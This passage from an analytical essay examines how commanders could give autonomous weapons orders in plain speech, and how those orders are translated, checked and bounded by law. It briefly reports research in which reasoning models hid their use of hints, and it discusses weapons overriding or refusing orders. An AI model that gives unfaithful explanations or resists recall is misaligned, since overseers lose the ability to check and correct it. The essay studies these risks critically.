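These rules contain a contradiction that is easy to miss in English but that software can find before release. An ambulance is a vehicle, so if one arrives at 03:00, the sentry must both block it and not block it.

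*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns an order in plain English into a controller for a machine. The software first divides everything the machine could do into a finite set of states, and labels each state with the statements that are true in it. A language model then translates the user's sentence into a formula. Fixed grammatical rules turn the formula back into English, and the user confirms it. Another program converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly those endless sequences of events that satisfy the formula. The software combines this automaton with the model of the machine and searches for states from which a controller can keep to the formula whatever happens. If the starting state is one of them, the resulting controller is correct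 by construction. If it isn't, the software can't guarantee that the machine will follow the order, and the user learns this in time to change it.

The guarantee covers the model, so it depends on the labels being correct. If the camera misidentifies an ambulance as a truck, the controller treats *ambulance* as false, and blocking the road satisfies every rule. If mud covers a light sensor, *dawn* never becomes true and the sentry holds the road all day. The logic also uses only true and false, so it can't express the judgement about disproportionate harm to civilians unless somebody first reduces it to a yes or no.

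### Advance control directives

Devitt models the "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, a medical document in which people set down what doctors should do to them if they can no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would similarly set down what a machine should do when its commander can't reach it or keep up with it. Devitt has in mind large swarms, very fast systems such as cyber defences, and very slow ones such as submarine drones, whose long patrols no one can watch attentively.

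Before the mission, a team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts runs it repeatedly in simulation. The team slows down fast systems so that people can examine each decision, and speeds up slow ones so that nobody gets bored. The team then writes down which situations the machine may meet, what it may do in each, and what triggers a change. The commander signs the resulting directive. During the mission, the machine compares its sensor readings with the situations in the directive and takes the authorised action. When contact resumes, it provides a record of what it did.

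Devitt suggests nine kinds of content: a description of the machine, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions and limits authorised, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, safety procedures, damaged machines, and record-keeping. Part of a directive for the bridge might read:

| Situation | Authorised | Forbidden |
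|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicle | Warn, then block the road | Firing |
| Ambulance | Let it pass and record it | Blocking, firing |
| Armoured vehicle that gives no recognition signal | Warn, block, ask for permission to fire | Firing without permission |
| Object the sentry can't classify | Report, keep the camera on it | Firing |
| No contact with the platoon | Continue as above until 05:12 | Firing |

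This settles far more than the earlier forms did, and a named person signs each line. Devitt points out that the planning must also cover inaction, such as whether an uncrewed boat on a secret patrol should help a stranded vessel and reveal its position.

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of branches, so ten conditions (such as whether it is dark, the link is up or the vehicle is armed) produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce over a million. No team can consider them all, so it has to group them, and the grouping reintroduces the gaps that the directive was meant to close. For example, an armoured ambulance fits two rows of the bridge table. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British, to argue for agile commanders and machines, but doesn't explain how a signed directive would stay agile.

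The medical comparison also has an important flaw, because patients sign for what happens to their own bodies, while the people on the bridge, like those around the farmhouse, have agreed to nothing. The commander's signature shows who is responsible, but the directive still has to be lawful and wise on other grounds. Devitt largely accepts this. The chapter offers a method and leaves others to determine the legal requirements and limits for each weapon. Its case study is Australia, which has not committed to the idea.

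### Plain speech and a language model

With plain speech, the commander says the order aloud. Software converts the sound to text and passes it to a language model, along with a list of the commands the machine accepts and perhaps a map. The model returns some of those commands with values filled in. A separate program can check them before the machine acts.

The model can translate the order once, before release, into settings or formulas that a person can inspect and that don't change afterwards. Or it can keep controlling the machine during the mission, reading its reports and issuing new commands until it determines that the job is done. Part of the interpretation then happens after release, so no one can review it in advance. Both designs are common in drone research. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*,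 surveyed 22 earlier systems and found that twelve used the model once per instruction, while at least eight ran it in a loop.

For the bridge, a language model has an advantage over the other forms. It was trained on a lot of text about checkpoints and ambulances, so it may well let the ambulance through without being told to. It would probably take "stop" to mean making vehicles halt. But it fills these gaps in the order by guessing, and the commander may not find out that it guessed. Rewording the order or running the model again could produce a different guess.

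### How accurately machines translate orders

Before language models were good enough for this, researchers trained small models to do it. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, used the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. They collected 1,053 examples from 230 people. Each person placed 14 troops, rated six goals from −100 to 100 (such as how much to seek battle), chose up to eight constraints from a list, and then described the strategy in their own words. The task was to recover the goals and constraints from the description and the troop positions. They compared their model with the 2023 version of ChatGPT and with human interpreters on 30 examples held back from training. The human interpreters gave 270 usable answers.

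| Interpreter | Goals right, of 6 | Constraints right, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

People did badly, too. The model sorted each goal into one of five bands, so random guessing would get an average of 1.2 out of six right. One reason for the low scores is that people use numbers differently, so one player's 60 for "seek battle" may be another's 90. All three interpreters did better on constraints, which suggests that a commander can convey what is forbidden more reliably than how much something matters. The test probably overstated the interpreters' ability, because the players chose from the official lists before writing and tended to repeat the official terms.

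More recently, Bayat and colleagues measured how well language models translate English into temporal logic, where software can check whether two formulas mean the same thing even if they look different. They generated 897 distinct formulas at random, added 578 rewritten versions, and paired each of the 1,475 with four English descriptions, one produced by fixed rules and three by language models, for a total of 5,900 pairs. The best of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 68% correctly from instructions alone and 69% when the prompt included a few examples. GPT-5.5 managed 63% and 67%, and the weakest model 45% and 47%.

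An older benchmark with only 43 formula patterns had produced accuracies of 95% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from the complexity of the formulas, since Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. Their formulas run to 80 symbols, while the four bridge rules joined together come to 22, so the bridge order is towards the easier end. Flawed English descriptions also lowered scores. People reviewed the ones that every model had failed on and rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised scores by about ten percentage points. Language models had written those paraphrases and had evidently lost some of the meaning before the translation began. Newer models may do better at both steps.

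*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) used requirements that read more like ordinary engineering prose, and models translated most of them correctly within a few attempts. People's difficulty ratings predicted the models' performance poorly. All the models had perfect scores on one requirement rated hard, but they repeatedly failed on two others. In one of those, the models often reversed the "if" and "then" parts.

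On the bridge, the rule that the sentry fires only with approval is *fire* → *approved*. Reversing it by mistake gives *approved* → *fire*, which requires the sentry to fire whenever it has approval and no longer forbids it to fire without approval. The two formulas contain the same words, so a tired reader could miss the error.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of rules in an order. If a model translated each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would translate all the rules in a ten-rule order correctly only about 60% of the time.

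### Language models in charge of drones

The machine has to carry out a spoken order as well as translate it. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), small open models steered a simulated drone by dialogue, and the best pairing of language and vision models completed 40% of its missions. Some models repeated the same command or answered in a format the drone couldn't use. Results on simple tasks improved quickly. *AeroGen* (2026), which gives the model a structured prompt and puts its output through fixed checks, produced working plans for all 20 navigation tasks on the first attempt, in five repetitions of each. A comparison system without those checks needed up to three attempts for several tasks, partly because it misread relative positions or lacked a take-off height.

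Ramos Silva and Burke ran the largest of these trials, with over 1,000 simulated flights. They treated the language model as an "untrusted commander". It could request any of 98 functions, but a separate server checked every command, required confirmation for dangerous ones and enforced a boundary the drone could not cross. Eight of eleven models completed at least 90% of the six flying missions. On real quadcopters, models from five companies flew a mission they had not seen before, and all ten flights succeeded. But ten flights is a small sample, since a system that failed a quarter of the time would still complete ten in a row about once in eighteen tries.

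Language models did worse on long missions. A fixed script flew a survey of nearly 38 minutes despite losing its connection for four minutes, but when language models supervised the same survey, six of nine scored attempts failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute much of the trouble with missions of several steps to their own design. The plan for the whole mission existed only in the model's working text. The server's reports covered single legs of the flight but seemed to describe all of it, and the models treated them that way. A sentry with the same flaw could turn back one car, receive a message that its task was complete, and stop guarding at midnight.

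In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), models that process both images and text flew 80 different episodes twice each, and they too had trouble knowing when a task was finished. They failed either by not recognising the target or by reaching it without declaring that they had arrived. When they got close enough to the target to succeed, open models of modest size did so less than half the time, while the leading models did so more than three quarters of the time. None of these trials involved weapons, an enemy trying to deceive the drone, or a person with a reason to flee.

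### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The US military wants to command whole fleets in plain speech. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that lets machines act on a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the warfare group, wanted people to command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without menus or programming. The contest has increasingly difficult rounds, and a company that fails one is eliminated.

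Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample orders from the instructions to companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" leaves almost nothing to interpret. Another order is to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow it, the software has to decide what a threat is, and the order omits what the machines should do if one crosses. The instructions also require the software to work when contact comes and goes, and to show operators accurately what the machines can do alone and whether anyone can reach them, "preventing false assumptions of control".

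In February, the Los Angeles Times carried a Bloomberg report, *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, that at least two of the selected bids included OpenAI's technology. According to unnamed people familiar with the plans, the companies would use only OpenAI's openly available model, and only to translate commanders' speech into digital instructions. The model would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. A diagram in a bid led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition placed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines. Some defence officials also wanted to limit such models to translation, and feared what would happen if one turned speech into operational decisions with no person checking.

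Confining a model to translation is a safeguard for an order such as the Los Angeles Times' example, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where USV means an uncrewed surface vessel. It protects much less against a misreading of "stop vehicles crossing". If a model with no authority over targets translates "stop" as "fire", it still turns an order to halt vehicles into an order to shoot at them. This risk matters more in the later rounds of the contest, which cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

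Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting a successful proposal, and that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The official reason was "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. A spokesperson quoted in Richman's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* (2026) added that AI should not serve autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were still involved in May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

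On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme was moving forward. ExecutiveGov reported that evaluators had tested entries live and judged whether they reduced operators' workload and worked with different kinds of vehicle. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that results would become public only when the contest ends. The contest was planned to last six months, but ten months after its launch, no published figure shows how often any of the software misread an order.

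### Which parts of an order should be rigid

The argument for rigid forms is that they are easier to review. Before release, a lawyer can check a list of settings and an engineer can run it thousands of times in simulation. Afterwards, an investigator can read it to see what the operator asked for. A loosely worded order allows much less of this, because its effect depends on how a model interprets it, and testing one wording gives limited assurance about the next. These are strong reasons to use a rigid form for a weapon that nobody can recall.

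But a rigid order can fail in situations its author did not foresee. The sentry with fixed settings blocks the ambulance every time. Defenders of looser orders can fairly argue that this is no safer for the patient than a model that gets it right nine times in ten. They can add that people make mistakes when filling in forms, and that a commander under fire may give a clearer order by speaking than by choosing from menus.

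The drone trials suggest a way to combine fixed settings with plain speech. Ramos Silva and Burke tried 110 times to get an aircraft to leave its permitted zone and never succeeded, although the same models often failed at long missions. The limit held because it was outside the model and did not depend on the model's understanding. Similarly, in an imaginary undersea battle in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, an order to attack ends with a spoken authorization code, which leaves less to interpret than the rest of the sentence.

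For the bridge, the platoon could give its order in plain speech and let a model choose where the sentry parks, how it hails drivers and whether an ambulance may pass. The area, the end time and the number of engagements would be fixed settings that the model can't change. With engagements set to zero, the sentry could delay an ambulance if the model misinterpreted "stop", but it could not kill the crew.

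Fixed settings work less well when the commander wants the sentry to fire. A boundary on a map is easy to enforce because the sentry can measure its own position. A rule to fire only at armoured vehicles requires the sentry to recognise them, and a separate program that checks the rule may rely on the same camera as the model it is checking. Until sentries can recognise targets as reliably as they measure position, the most dependable fixed setting for firing is approval mode, which requires contact with the commander when the sentry requests approval.

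## Checking how the machine has read the order

A person can approve a machine's plan without finding out how the machine interpreted the order. Suppose the sentry at the bridge shows its plan before release: park at the east end, point the camera along the road and stay until 05:12. The platoon leader sees nothing wrong and approves it. But the plan would look the same whether the software had translated "stop" as blocking the road or as firing, because the two readings lead to different actions only when a vehicle arrives.

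### The intention gap

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, raised a broader version of this problem in MIT Technology Review in April 2026. In the essay's Italian version, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, Maoz (2026) calls human intervention in AI warfare an illusion because people don't fully understand how AI works inside. Maoz calls this problem the "intention gap". A reply on the forum LessWrong, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, summarises it as the gap between what an AI system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the weapon fires. Maoz wants more research into what happens inside these systems, partly with tools that neuroscientists use to study human intentions.

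The reply is that people are opaque too. A strike depends on analysts who piece together fragments of intelligence, lawyers who work from fixed tables of expected damage, and commanders who read tidied-up briefings. The law has also never required commanders to know a weapon's inner workings. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk strike must know how the missile performs, how it fails and what rules govern its use, but needn't understand its guidance algorithm. On this view, armed forces should measure and publish each component's error rates, and hold officers accountable for using the component with that knowledge.

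The point about people is sound, but the Tomahawk comparison is weaker when the order is in plain speech. Engineers can test a missile many times on the same kind of instruction, but a spoken order may be one that nobody has given before. Error rates on earlier orders are therefore only a rough guide, and someone still has to check how the machine has read the new one.

The reply's main example is a US strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. According to the reply, a preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, which human analysts, lawyers and commanders had also failed to catch. The regional US commander has confirmed that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign, but that doesn't establish what they contributed to this strike. If the investigation is right, checking how a machine had read the order would not have saved the school,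 because the people giving the order had the same wrong information.

### Checks before release

The simplest check is the back-brief, in which a subordinate restates an order to the person who gave it before acting. A machine that repeats the commander's words shows only that it received them. A useful back-brief replaces each vague word with an action. For example, it might state that the sentry will block the road to every vehicle, including ambulances, from 22:00 to 05:12, and will not fire at any of them. This catches a misheard place name, a wrong time or a missing exception. It is worse at catching words that the two sides use in different senses, or events that the order doesn't mention. In Shattuck and Woods' study, the captains all briefed their orders back, but about half of their later decisions did not match what their superiors wanted.

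The source of the restatement also matters. Bayat and colleagues' software produces its English sentence from the formula by fixed rules, so the sentence describes the instructions the machine will follow. If a language model writes the back-brief separately, it can paraphrase the order correctly even when the instructions contain a mistake.

The next step is to show the planned actions on a map, with the route, the parking place, the camera's field of view and the times. A platoon leader would notice at once that the sentry had chosen the wrong bridge, or had interpreted "watch the bridge" as parking in the middle of it. But the map leaves out anything the sentry would do only in response to an event, including firing.

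Simulation can reveal those conditional actions. The platoon could simulate the night with an ambulance, its own truck, a car halfway across at 05:12 and a driver who doesn't slow down. If the software had read "stop" as "fire", the last case would probably show it. However, people simulate only the cases they think of, and if the simulator labels the ambulance as an ambulance, the test can't show that the real camera will mistake it for a truck.

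If a language model still controls the sentry during the mission, its response may also vary between runs. A sentry that mishandled the ambulance one time in twenty would pass all of ten independent runs about 60% of the time. The platoon would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

Clarifying questions reveal gaps in the order. If a robot sentry asks whether to block ambulances, the commander can add an exception for them. But the machine won't ask about an order it has confidently misread. One remedy is to have it translate the order several times and ask about any differences. This would catch a misreading of "stop" as "fire" if it appeared in three of ten translations, but not if it appeared in all ten. Questions also take up the commander's time, and a commander who has just answered fifteen trivial ones may not read the sixteenth carefully.

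Finally, a person confirms the order. Confirmation catches only what that person notices in the material from the other checks, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. But it also makes a named person answerable for the order, which is meaningful only if the weapon carries the same instructions that person confirmed. If the software translates the order again after the platoon leader confirms it, the weapon carries instructions the platoon leader has not approved.

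### What a machine should show its supervisor

A person can confirm an order sensibly only if the display shows the right information. Much of the research on this uses the 2014 Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes the model's three levels.

| Level | What the machine shows | Example from the bridge |
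|---|---|---|
| 1. What it is doing | Its state, goals and plans | Blocking the road |
| 2. Why | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The order covers all vehicles, and this one has no medical markings |
| 3. What it expects | Predicted results, chances of success and uncertainty | The driver will probably turn back, but fog makes the distance uncertain |

The second level helps most in finding a misread order. Chen and colleagues give the example of a machine that bases its plan on three constraints. If the machine explains this, a person who knows that one of them no longer matters can tell the machine to ignore it. Otherwise, the person might never realise that the constraint had shaped the plan.

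*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested whether such information improves people's decisions. Students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through 24 missions, eight at each level of transparency. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as an alternative. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommended plan wrong. The students' task was therefore roughly that of a platoon leader comparing a machine's plan with the purpose of an order.

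*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organization, gives the results. The first row below comes from subtracting the gains it reports.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

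Neither workload nor response time changed significantly. Each set contained five correct plans and three wrong ones, so participants' overall accuracy was about 68% with the plan only, 80% with reasons added and 86% with uncertainty added as well. Someone who accepted every first plan would have been right 63% of the time, so human review added very little when the display showed only the plan. Even with the fullest display, participants approved 19% of the wrong plans.

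Reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones, while information about uncertainty helped them almost entirely with rejecting bad ones. For a weapon, helping people reject bad plans may be more valuable, because a wrong approval can kill people who have no part in the fighting.

In other experiments, people given more information took longer to respond. Chen and colleagues describe a replication by Stowers and colleagues in which people again performed best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but were slower. In an earlier study by Helldin and colleagues, people who saw how accurate and certain the sensors were classified more targets correctly, but decided more slowly and had a higher workload. A few extra seconds could matter a great deal once a missile is on its way, but they hardly matter when a platoon leader is reviewing an order before release.

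More detail can also make decisions worse. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while software recommended route changes. They accepted fewer bad recommendations when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the age of the report, the improvement disappeared, perhaps because participants didn't know how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. Yet participants who saw the report's age trusted the software more than those who saw only the reason, so an operator's trust in a display is poor evidence that the display works.

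More recent studies support giving reasons, but their support for showing uncertainty is more mixed. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), greater transparency helped people accept correct advice, tell good advice from bad and reach correct decisions faster, and they reported less workload. Telling them whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. This may differ from Mercado and colleagues' result because their display named the source of the doubt, such as fog that might affect speed. A general confidence rating doesn't show people where to look for a problem.

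In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues studied a machine's supporting information separately from its advice. They gave 142 students 120 missions each, with up to a minute per mission to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles. The software recommended a vehicle in half of the missions, and its recommendations and supporting information were both sometimes wrong. Some students saw no supporting information, some saw scores for each vehicle's speed, fuel use and risk of discovery, and some also saw how the software had calculated the scores.

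Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, but also worse at noticing when the supporting information was wrong. Extra information sped up decisions and reduced workload, but significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which transparency left people no better at rejecting wrong advice, or made them worse, so Mercado and colleagues' rise from 55% to 81% is among the more favourable results.

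These results suggest showing the machine's interpretation of the order first and asking the commander to look for errors in it, then showing the recommended plan. Gegoff and colleagues did not test that sequence. The students in these experiments were choosing vehicles and plans at a computer, a very different task from deciding whether a weapon has understood whom it may attack.

### When the explanation may be wrong

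In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the software's supporting information was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. Commanders can't assume the same of a language model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests in which researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that fluent reasoning can omit what determined an answer, so a language model's back-brief needs checking against its instructions and its behaviour in simulation.

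Systems that keep learning are harder still to check. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) explains that an interface gives people control only if it is usable and they are trained to use it. If the system changes as it learns, operators need new kinds of training to keep understanding it accurately and to judge how far to trust it. Dashboards that show part of the AI's process can help, but they also give operators more complicated information to interpret, which Puscas warns can compromise control.

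Learning can also invalidate a check. If the sentry passes its simulation at 20:00 and learning changes its software at 21:00, the platoon releases a different machine from the one it tested. The platoon has to either stop the learning before the checks begin or repeat the checks after every change.

### Machines that question orders

A commander can also give an order that is clear but unlawful or mistaken. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) proposes that future machines should refuse such orders, including lawful ones that show evidence of human error. Separate components would keep verifying the target, keep assessing whether the expected harm to civilians was disproportionate, and look for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation.

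Grimal and Pollard compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet. The comparison therefore supports both sides, since such a system can also override a pilot who has made no mistake.

Designers would also have to choose a standard for when the machine should refuse an order, and armies use different standards. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, while German practice requires orders to respect human dignity and be useful for service.

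The main objection is that a machine able to refuse a lawful order would take away some of the commander's authority but none of the accountability. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. The decision whether to carry out the order would effectively pass to whoever wrote the rule for refusing, perhaps years earlier and with no knowledge of the battle. Defenders can reply that soldiers may refuse unlawful orders without destroying command, but soldiers, unlike machines, answer personally for a wrongful refusal.

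Grimal and Pollard also cite the view that disobeying an unlawful order requires agency and nuanced reasoning. They assume future machines capable enough to be considered conscious, at least on first impression. Some refusals require neither agency nor nuanced reasoning. For example, a sentry already refuses every order to fire if people have set its permitted engagements to zero beforehand. Detecting a desire for revenge in a commander's voice is a much more doubtful task, and an error could stop a necessary attack.

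Letting a weapon question an order is easier to defend than letting it refuse one. If someone ordered the sentry to fire on a vehicle with medical markings, it could hold fire, report that the markings conflict with the order, and require a named officer to decide. The commander would keep the authority to decide and gain a chance to notice a mistake. The weapon could still refuse outright if an order broke a limit that nobody may waive, such as a ban on attacking a working hospital that the enemy isn't misusing. It should not be able to question or refuse an order to cease fire or return, because a weapon that could override its own recall would be more dangerous than one that obeyed a mistaken order to stop.

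A question takes a few minutes at most before release, but afterwards it requires a working link and someone free to answer in time.

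## Meeting the rules on limits and human intervention

No treaty in force specifies how often a person must be able to intervene after releasing an autonomous weapon. The existing rules mostly limit how long the weapon may stay active, where it may operate, and which targets it may attack. These limits can still require people to contact the weapon again. For example, if its permission to attack expires after six hours, someone must renew it at least every six hours or the weapon has to stop. But the commander usually chooses how long the permission lasts, and only the treaties on mines set numerical limits.

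### The figures in the mine treaties

After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, drifted off the coast of China and kept sinking fishing and merchant boats. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII of 1907. Article 1 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

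The one-hour limit restricts where a mine can be dangerous as well as for how long. In an hour, a mine moving at 2 knots can drift at most 2 nautical miles from where its crew lost control of it, so it must be within an area of about 13 square nautical miles. After a day, that area would be more than 7,200 square nautical miles. A one-hour limit would do little to contain a faster weapon. A drone flying at 100 knots could reach any point in an area 2,500 times as large as the mine's in that hour, and keeping it within 2 nautical miles would require a limit of 72 seconds.

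Only unanchored mines have a fixed time limit. For anchored mines, Article 3 requires the warring states to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If the states stop watching the mines, they must warn shipping as soon as military needs allow.

The treaty's legal force is weak. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, reports that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, partly because it is binding only if every state fighting in the war is a party. The treaty also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound or magnetism without contact. The study nevertheless concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law.

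Amended Protocol II, the 1996 revision of the landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, gives more figures. The figures for anti-personnel mines depend on how the mines reach the ground and who guards them.

| Anti-personnel mine | How long it may stay dangerous |
|---|---|
| Scattered by aircraft or artillery | At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days |
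| Laid by hand outside a marked area | The same |
| Laid by hand in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor | No fixed limit |
| Directional mine close to the unit that placed it, in an area soldiers monitor but have not fenced | 72 hours, after which the ordinary rules apply |

Under the protocol, the time a mine may stay active depends on how closely people supervise it. A mine needs no timer where soldiers and a fence keep civilians out. If there are soldiers but no fence, the limit is three days. If nobody is there, the mine has to disable itself, although if an army scattered 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could still be live after 30 days and up to 10 after 120. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the Ottawa Convention of 1997.

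Both treaties limit how long a weapon may stay dangerous unattended. Neither requires anyone to contact a mine, so a weapon that nobody can reach is acceptable if it becomes harmless on schedule.

### The American directive

The US rules on autonomous weapons have no such figures. The current public version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. The primer adds that human judgement can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

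Since 2012, the directive has required a weapon to finish within the intended time, or else stop or ask an operator. Since 2023, the rule has also covered the intended geographic area and other operational constraints.

Suppose a commander sends a search weapon to destroy a missile launcher in a particular valley within 20 minutes. The weapon may attack the launcher there without further approval, but if the launcher drives into the next valley after 15 minutes, the weapon must end the search or request permission to continue. If the commander had intended a two-hour search of both valleys, the same weapon could have carried it out without contacting anyone.

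The rule therefore depends on intentions, and commanders don't always write these down. If the order gives no time or area, almost any search can later appear to match the commander's intentions. Anyone investigating a strike needs a record, made before the weapon is released, of how long it was supposed to search and how far it was supposed to go.

The directive's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon is its closest thing to a rule on how often people must intervene. Operators must be able to intervene and stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the permitted delay depends on how fast the weapon can do harm. If a gun can fire on a second airliner ten seconds after the first, its operator must be able to stop it within ten seconds, while the operator of a slow underwater vehicle might have an hour.

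But this definition covers only one category, and the directive also permits autonomous weapons outside it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles can skip a special review. Most other autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need. The Pentagon therefore gives developers a reason to keep operators able to intervene, but does not require it for all autonomous weapons.

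A separate rule covers semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Designers must ensure that, if communications degrade or fail, the weapon doesn't select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. This prevents a lost signal from turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The rule doesn't apply to weapons that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous, so an approved autonomous drone that lost contact could keep selecting and engaging targets within its intended time and area.

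This text may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to a dispute in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in bombing. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

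CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants a broader definition of "weapon system" that also covers the software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike. Under the present approach, reviewers might check only whether an operator can recall a drone. If the definition included this software, they would also have to check whether anyone could correct an error in it before the error affected the next drone.

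### What the duties in the law of armed conflict imply

The treaties of international humanitarian law don't mention autonomous weapons, so lawyers infer the rules from duties that apply to every weapon. The main text, Additional Protocol I of 1977, requires constant care to spare civilians. It also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States and Türkiye have not joined this treaty, although many of its rules are also part of customary law.

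"Constant care" can't mean that a person must watch every weapon all the time, because that would make an ordinary unguided rocket unlawful. If "becomes apparent" meant that a commander without contact had no further duty, since nothing could become apparent, a commander could escape the duty by cutting the link.

McFarland's 2022 article, *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, offers a middle way between these readings. According to its summary, the law places its duties on people, so those responsible for an attack must remain able in practice to meet those duties when a machine does part of the work. They need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power to change that behaviour when circumstances change.

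McFarland treats the requirement for human intervention as risk management, in which responsible people watch for, and respond to, developments that would make the risk of a violation unacceptably high. McFarland does not conclude that people must always be able to intervene, because armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer in flight and leave mines in place for long periods without direct supervision. An autonomous weapon may also reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely.

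Suppose the platoon now allows the sentry at the bridge to fire on up to two armoured vehicles before 05:12, and the two sides agree a truce at 01:00. If the platoon can reach the sentry, it can set the number of allowed engagements back to zero. If it can't, the sentry could break the truce at any time until 05:12. If truce talks were already under way at 22:00, the commander should have foreseen this and either kept a link or set an earlier end time. If nobody had reason to expect a truce, the gap in contact would be easier to defend.

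McFarland also lists risks particular to autonomous weapons. Complex software may behave unexpectedly, and automated systems tend to fail in situations their designers did not prepare them for. If nobody can intervene, the failure may continue. A soldier who shoots at the wrong truck will probably notice the driver's reaction, but a machine that misclassifies one kind of truck as a tank may repeat the error with every truck that follows. It is therefore useful for operators to be able to stop a weapon, even if they expect never to do so.

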